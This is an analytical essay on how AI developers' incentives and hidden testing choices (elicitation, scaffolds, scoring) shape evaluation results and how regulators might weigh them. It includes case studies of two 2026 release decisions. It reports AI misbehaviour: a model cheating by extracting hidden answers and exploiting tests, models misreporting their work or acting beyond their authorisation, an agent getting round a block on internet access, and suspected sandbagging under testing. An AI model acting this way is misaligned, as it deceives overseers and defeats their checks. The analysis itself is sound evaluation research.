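The average gain does not appear in the equation for β. A regulator learns more from a developer that everyone knows badly wants to raise alarm than from one whose motive is probably neutral but could be strong in either direction. The dispute over which way developers lean therefore reduces the value of a test result, while a known profit motive does not.

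Developers with nothing to gain suffer too. If one of them makes no effort and gets a result of 13, the regulator still subtracts 0.61 for the average developer's effort and puts a weight of 0.61 on the rest, giving an estimate of about 11.5. If everyone knew that this developer had nothing to gain, the estimate would be 12.4.

Other developers benefit from doubt about their motives. Nguyen shows that the option to distort their reports makes managers better off on average if the variance of the gain exceeds the square of its average. When the gain is known to be 1, the option lowers the developer's payoff by 0.32, and the developer would welcome a rule that removed it. When the gain has a variance of 4, the option raises the average payoff by 0.57. Companies may therefore resist strict testing rules most when the public is most divided about their motives, which is also when regulators would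 learn the most from such rules.

Disclosing the motive helps in this model, although Li and Madarász found that it could make cheap talk less informative. A test result is informative even when everyone knows the motive, and doubt about the motive only adds noise. Evidence from company accounts supports this. After American companies had to disclose more about executives' pay from 2006, investors reacted more strongly to the earnings reports of the companies affected. For AI developers, the equivalent would be publishing how executives' bonuses and shareholdings depend on a product launch or a new law.

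*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how well they can game a measure. When more depends on the measure, it reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. Showing it to additional observers can therefore make it less useful to the original ones. Suppose a test result that only regulators used to read also starts to affect the share price, and every developer's gain doubles. The variance of the gain rises from 4 to 16, and the weight that regulators should give the result falls from 0.61 to 0.47.

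### What a developer can do out of sight

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. It is one of several choices that can move a test result without anybody falsifying it:

| Choice | To make a system look more dangerous | To make it look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Spend months on prompts, tools and extra training | Use a simple prompt and no tools |
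| Tasks | Pick tasks like those the model has practised | Pick tasks that depend on a skill it lacks |
| Safeguards | Switch off the training and filters that make it refuse | Leave them on and count refusals as failures |
| Attempts | Allow hundreds and count any success | Allow one |
| Scoring | Give credit for partial or rule-breaking solutions | Demand complete solutions within the rules |
| Timing | Test the latest version and announce the result before a vote | Test an early version and finish training afterwards |

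A developer can also have a good reason for either choice. Judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model calls for a test without safeguards, while judging what a customer could do calls for one with them. An outsider can therefore infer little about a developer's motive from which test it chose.

Elicitation differs from effort in the signal-jamming model because it can raise an AI model's score only up to what the AI model can actually do. A developer that wants alarm and tries hard may therefore give regulators a more accurate result than a neutral developer that tries moderately. A falsely low score is much easier to produce than a falsely high one, so a regulator should give high scores more weight than low ones, provided that the AI model solved the tasks honestly and had not seen the answers.

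*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives some evidence of how much these choices can affect results. The researchers tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more computing than usual. Benchmark runs typically have a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the researchers raised the limit from the usual 64,000 or so to 5 million. They also let models submit up to 999 answers and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. The larger limits raised scores substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, cybersecurity, hard mathematics and tasks in a computer terminal, but less on some other benchmarks.

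Timing affected the results of the same study. Anthropic gave the institute two versions of Claude Mythos Preview at different stages, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on computer networks.

Another hidden choice is the scaffold, the program around a model that controls how it plans, which tools it can use and when it stops. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, with three attempts at each question. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. Opus also gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, although Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on their scaffolds.

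The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. On the easier tasks, excluding spoiled runs reduced Opus's gap from 13 points to 3. Starace, a single researcher with a limited budget, published all the versions. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may explain part of its deficit.

Starace cites a larger difference from Pimpale and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62 percent with a lot. Starace also cites more reassuring results. Gringras (2026) ran 62,808 tests of how safely models behave and found that scaffolds made little difference once the question format was the same. Ndzomga (2026) found that scaffolds changed scores but left the ranking of models stable. Discretion thus seems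 to affect claims about how capable a model is more than claims about which model is ahead.

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways companies obstruct knowledge about risk. Companies can influence what research people do and how, control who sees the results, shape how far others trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging the risk. Signal-jamming is an example of the first practice, and withholding test results is an example of the second. The paper is about companies that preclude, conceal or distort information about risk, and a cigarette maker had no reason to exaggerate the harm from smoking, so its historical cases are a better guide to the right-hand column of the table above than to the left.

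### One model and three measurements

The best public example of how much a scoring rule can matter comes from an outside body, METR (2026), which reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put exploits in its submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

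| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer could publish the low figure to reassure people or the high one to alarm them. Either choice would be defensible, because cheating breaks the rules of the test, but a model that can break into the test has shown an ability that matters for safety.

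METR published all three figures and said that it considered none of them a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR added that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change all three figures before scoring begins.

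### Fixed protocols, reported effort and outside replication

A protocol that fixes the elicitation, tasks, safeguards, attempts and scoring for every developer would turn hidden effort into a known constant. In the numerical example, this would raise the weight on the result from 0.61 back to 0.80, whatever the developers' motives.

A fixed level of testing effort can fall increasingly short of what newer models can do. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models made better use of large token limits, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. A developer that kept the token limit it set two years ago would be following its protocol exactly, yet understating the danger by more with each new model. A protocol needs a schedule for raising its limits, set by someone other than the developer.

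Testers also depart from their protocols. Starace preregistered a plan and later listed the departures from it. The models ran with their reasoning mode off because the costs were unpredictable. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, and a final check on unseen questions never happened. These are ordinary problems, and a company that wanted a different result could cite the same problems to justify its changes. A regulator should therefore treat unexplained departures as bad news and also ask for the result under the original plan.

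No test protocol covers what the developer did in training. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, because such training pressures a model to hide its intentions. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders cannot settle whether this has happened by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

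The second remedy is to report the effort instead of holding it at a set level. If regulators could see exactly how hard a developer tried, they would subtract the effect of that effort, and the developer would gain nothing by trying to shift the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that a claim about what a model can do, without the details of elicitation, is really a claim about a testing configuration. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of computing budgets, which would keep a developer from choosing the one budget that suits it. The low end of the range would also show regulators what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the high end what a well-funded one could.

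Computing and attempts are easy to log, and staff time is fairly easy. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. The engineers' cleverness, however, can't be logged. A partial report still helps if it closes off the easiest ways of shifting a result. If it doubled the cost of hidden effort in the example, the weight on the result would rise from 0.61 to 0.72, the same as if the spread of the developers' gains were halved.

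Outside replication can do more. Suppose an independent tester with no hidden motive runs a test with the same noise variance of 1 and errors unrelated to the developer's. Its result alone would explain 80 percent of the variance in danger, and both results together would explain 87 percent. The second test also gives the developer less reason to shift its own result, because the weight on that result falls from 0.61 to 0.35. The developer then makes a little over half as much hidden effort as before.

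These gains shrink if the tester depends on the developer. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own scaffold, and a tester that used only that guide would inherit whatever the developer had built into it. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says that it understood the review as a check for confidential information and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

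*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the tobacco industry to argue that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence exists. It calls for independent verification of companies' claims. The tobacco information came out through lawsuits, after devastating harm to public health. The remedies Ezell and Bucknall list include moving risk assessments outside the company, limiting confidentiality protections and protecting people who report risks. For an arrangement like METR's, a law could let the developer redact trade secrets but leave the tester free to publish its conclusions.

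## Two developer decisions of 2026 read with the models

Outside testers saw only part of the evidence behind the two best-known safety decisions of 2026. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, from general release. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in internal safety tests. Both companies put off sales, so their decisions are better evidence of danger than a warning given in an interview. How much better depends on what each company claimed and what other reasons it might have had for holding a model back.

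### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced a programme that let a closed group of organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to release the model to the public but hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

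Anthropic claimed that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It forecast that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers. A regulator should assess the claim that releasing the model to everyone in April would have given attackers substantial help.

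Anthropic stood to gain if people believed the model could hack better than nearly everyone, because such a model is probably good at ordinary programming too. It published the model's coding scores alongside the warning. The partners got a head start on attackers that security teams outside the group did not get. Anthropic also risked restrictions like those the Commerce Department imposed two months later, though the April warning may have had nothing to do with them.

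A developer whose model was no better at hacking than those already on sale would normally have released it, especially if, as Anthropic reported, it had the highest coding scores of any model. The developer might still have restricted access if it wanted publicity or lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Anthropic's price for partners who used up their credits was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. That is about three times what OpenAI charges for its newest top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The price suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run, although it may only reflect what the model was worth to its users.

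The credits and the lost sales cannot both have cost Anthropic a lot. If capacity was short, every token given to a partner was one Anthropic could have sold, so the credits cost close to their face value of $100 million, but a general release would have earned little extra. If capacity was plentiful, the credits cost far less than that, but Anthropic lost whatever the public would have paid. Even the face value is small beside Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic went without the public sales for nine weeks. According to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*, a model of the same class went on general sale on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, while Anthropic kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for approved users.

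Outsiders could check some of the evidence. Anthropic described three findings that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

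Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and anyone who later sees the text can confirm that it produces the same code. Anthropic therefore cannot invent a flaw later and claim to have known about it in April. It can still withhold the details of less serious findings, so if a hash's details remain unpublished after there has been time for a repair, readers have reason to assume that the flaw is minor.

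Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 271 additional fixes in April with the model's help, more than 20 times its monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Firefox's code is open, so outsiders can inspect the fixes. But a first scan with any strong new tool may find a backlog of flaws, and the total does not show how many of the fixed flaws would have helped an attacker.

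eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* pointed out that nobody outside the programme could check the claim of thousands of flaws. By June, according to The Context (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000, and it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. More people could then have contradicted Anthropic, though they depended on it for access.

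The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which reported in April that the model finished a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Even the low end matters if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, five attempts at a 30 percent success rate give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, and ten attempts at 7 percent give about even odds. The main doubt is whether the result would carry over to real systems. The institute noted that these often have additional protections, according to Digital Applied (2026), and on a defended network a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

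Anthropic decided which software to scan, how much computing to use and how to count the results. Each of these hidden choices could have made its figures more impressive. They matter much less for the institute's result, because the institute ran the test itself.

The warning reached several audiences. Anthropic mentioned its talks with US officials and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, a position that also serves its commercial interests as an American developer. Investors were also an audience because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Outsiders do not know whether the risk of alarming officials was large enough to keep the public warning honest.

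Sceptics had a precedent in GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 but withheld on safety grounds. InfoQ (2026) reported a Reddit discussion that recalled GPT-2, as well as online comments that Mythos Preview might be very expensive and unremarkable outside security. GPT-2 proved fairly harmless, so developers do sometimes withhold harmless models. But OpenAI sold no language models in 2019, so it lost no sales by withholding GPT-2. A sceptic could also doubt that Mythos Preview was very dangerous, since anyone could buy a closely related model nine weeks later.

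The independent developer Simon Willison took the other side on the day of the announcement. His post, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), relayed Anthropic's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. On this reading, the nine weeks gave software makers time to repair their software and Anthropic time to build the safeguards it had said it would build.

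Restricted access has since become lasting. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for approved security professionals. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers. Infobae reports that OpenAI tightened the limits for GPT-6.2 in November and conceded that the new models were less useful even for permitted security work. Publicity alone doesn't explain well why a company would make a product worse for paying customers, but fear of lawsuits could, even if the company didn't believe a catastrophe was likely.

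The most useful further test would be to have Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model in April, search the same software for flaws with the same computing budget. If it found most of the flaws Mythos Preview found, there was little reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's records could also show whether the company widened access when its safeguards were ready or when it had more chips.

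### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it said it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it tells users about its work.

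Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* gives more detail from Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, the new model was less honest about what it had and had not done. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits.

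OpenAI's claim is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6.1 Astra was too powerful to sell, and it had already released GPT-6 Astra, which met the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). Restricting access works against misuse because the company can choose its customers, but it works less well against a model that exceeds its instructions, which can harm even the most trustworthy customer. The claim to assess is therefore that GPT-6.1 Astra was enough worse than its predecessor to expose ordinary users to noticeably more harm.

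OpenAI could gain trust from this decision at a time when it badly needed it. Over the summer its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it disclosed on 25 September that an agent in training had got round a block on internet access, although this was a different model. State governments were another audience for the decision. A spokesperson told the press that OpenAI would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

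The admission also went against OpenAI's commercial interest, so it deserves extra weight. Hacking ability can help advertise a model, but no business wants an assistant that misreports its own work. The admission would have hurt OpenAI's business more if customers had already been using the model.

A developer with a well-behaved model would probably have launched it at the conference, where OpenAI has presented new products before. But such a developer could also have had a commercial reason to drop the model. The next day OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said had "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price, and it added GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. If GPT-6.1 Astra was only slightly better than Sol, OpenAI lost little by dropping it, and safety was a flattering reason to give. Ordinary quality control could also explain the decision, since a model that misreports its work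 is a poor product even if it does no serious harm.

OpenAI went 50 days without a new top model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index by the research firm Artificial Analysis. On that index Fable 5.2 now scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62, Carbon 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 57. OpenAI lost some ground during the autumn, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that loss GPT-6.1 Astra would have prevented.

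Outsiders could check almost none of what OpenAI said, since they could not buy the model and the public account rests mainly on Jain's interview. OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, so it could have changed either. Even the comparison with GPT-6 Astra depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

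The successor to GPT-6.1 Astra provides an indirect check on OpenAI's decision to shelve that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A sceptic could conclude that OpenAI lowered its bar once rivals had caught up. A more trusting reader could answer that leaving out an obstacle may be milder than misstating what one has done, that the permissions problem seems to be gone, and that OpenAI published the remaining fault itself.

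The bad result in September is also easier to trust than the better results in November, because a model that behaves better under observation can pass an honesty test without being honest but is unlikely to fail one by accident. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that this led it to underperform in biology tests, since OpenAI's own tests found very little progress while the outside tester Sequitur Research found large improvements.

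Scores for all three versions of Astra on the same tests, shown against OpenAI's threshold, would best distinguish the two readings. It would also help to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6.1 Astra with further training. If it is, OpenAI delayed a product by seven weeks rather than abandoning it. OpenAI has put off its stock-market listing until next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If its prospectus then explains the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, that account will be more credible than an interview because OpenAI could be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

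### Calls for a slowdown that apply only if rivals join

Calls for a slowdown, like those of Amodei and Altman in September, cost a company much less than shelving a model. A company that will slow down only when its rivals do can make such a call and carry on as before. OpenAI's pause after the training incident of 20 September is better evidence. The company stopped training its most capable models without waiting for its rivals, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. If the pause was really about faulty containment, one would expect it to last until OpenAI had fixed the fault.

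A conditional offer can still be informative if the company making it thinks that others may accept. Take the two racing labs from the earlier example, where a catastrophe costs each lab 100 and a joint pause that prevents it costs each lab 10. A lab that privately puts the probability of danger at 30 percent expects to gain 20 from a joint pause, while a lab that puts it at 3 percent expects to lose 7. Suppose that offering to pause earns either lab goodwill worth 1, and that the rival accepts with probability q. The worried lab always makes the offer. The unworried lab makes it only if

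7q < 1

which means that q is below about 14 percent. If acceptance is less likely than that, both labs make the offer and it carries no information. If acceptance is more likely, only the worried lab makes it.

The offer also has to be specific enough for a rival to accept. If a company does not say how much it would slow down, who else must join and how anyone would check, or if it requires every competitor in the world to join, q is practically zero. Amodei's November call for a law is more specific, but Congress may never pass one, so he probably gave up little by making it.

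If a rival does accept, whether the lab keeps its word is further evidence. The unworried lab would lose 7 by doing so, so it would look for an excuse to back out.

A leading company may want a pause even if it sees no danger. If freezing the race in its current state were worth 8 to the unworried lab, it would gain 1 from a joint pause and would propose one however likely the rival was to accept. This gives some force to Karpf's remark that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A proposal is better evidence of danger when it comes from a company that is behind or that would lose its lead. The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November were therefore somewhat more informative than Amodei's proposals, since Anthropic was ahead on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. This assumes the index reflects who was ahead, and the companies' unreleased models may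 rank differently.

### From the answers to likelihood ratios

The probabilities below are assumptions about what a sceptical reader and a trusting reader might reasonably think, given these facts.

Suppose both readers think Anthropic would restrict a dangerous model with probability 0.9. The sceptic thinks it would also restrict a harmless one with probability 0.45, because of publicity and scarce capacity, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The trusting reader thinks lost sales would usually deter it from restricting a harmless model and puts that probability at 0.09, so the ratio is 10.

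The UK institute's test is separate evidence. Suppose a dangerous model would do at least as well as Mythos Preview did with probability 0.6. For a model with little chance against real defences, the sceptic puts that probability at 0.3 and the trusting reader at 0.12, so their likelihood ratios are 2 and 5. If Anthropic's motives did not affect the test, these ratios multiply with the earlier ones, giving 4 and 50 for the two pieces of evidence together.

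For GPT-6.1 Astra, suppose a developer that found serious faults would shelve the model and say why with probability 0.3, since it could also fix the faults quietly or disclose them and release the model anyway. The sceptic thinks a developer without serious faults would shelve the model and blame such faults with probability 0.15, because a company that wants to drop a redundant model can usually find something wrong with it. The trusting reader puts this probability at 0.015, because staff who had seen the results could expose the pretext. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 for the sceptic and 20 for the trusting reader.

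The claim here is that AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down. The sceptic thinks that any developer would make a conditional call for a slowdown, so the call has a ratio of 1. The trusting reader thinks that a worried developer would make it with probability 0.9 and an unworried one with probability 0.6, so the ratio is 1.5.

| Evidence | Reader | Assumed likelihood ratio | From a prior of 5% | From a prior of 20% | From a prior of 50% |
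|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Sceptical | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | Trusting | 10 | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Restricting Mythos Preview, plus the UK test | Sceptical | 4 | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| Restricting Mythos Preview, plus the UK test | Trusting | 50 | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sceptical | 2 | 10% | 33% | 67% |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Trusting | 20 | 51% | 83% | 95% |
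| Conditional call for a slowdown | Sceptical | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Conditional call for a slowdown | Trusting | 1.5 | 7% | 27% | 60% |

A reader's prior can matter more than their trust in the developer. After the UK test, a sceptic who started at 50 percent thinks it more likely that Mythos Preview was dangerous than a trusting reader who started at 5 percent. If a sceptical and a trusting regulator both started at 20 percent, they would end at 50 and 93 percent, and both would support any precaution that cost less than half the harm it prevented. After the GPT-6.1 decision they would end at 33 and 83 percent, so both would support a precaution only if it cost less than a third of the harm.

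These figures apply only to the specific claims. A model can be good at hacking, or bad at reporting what it has done, even if AI never threatens humanity, so both decisions have ratios much closer to 1 for the claim that AI could cause human extinction.
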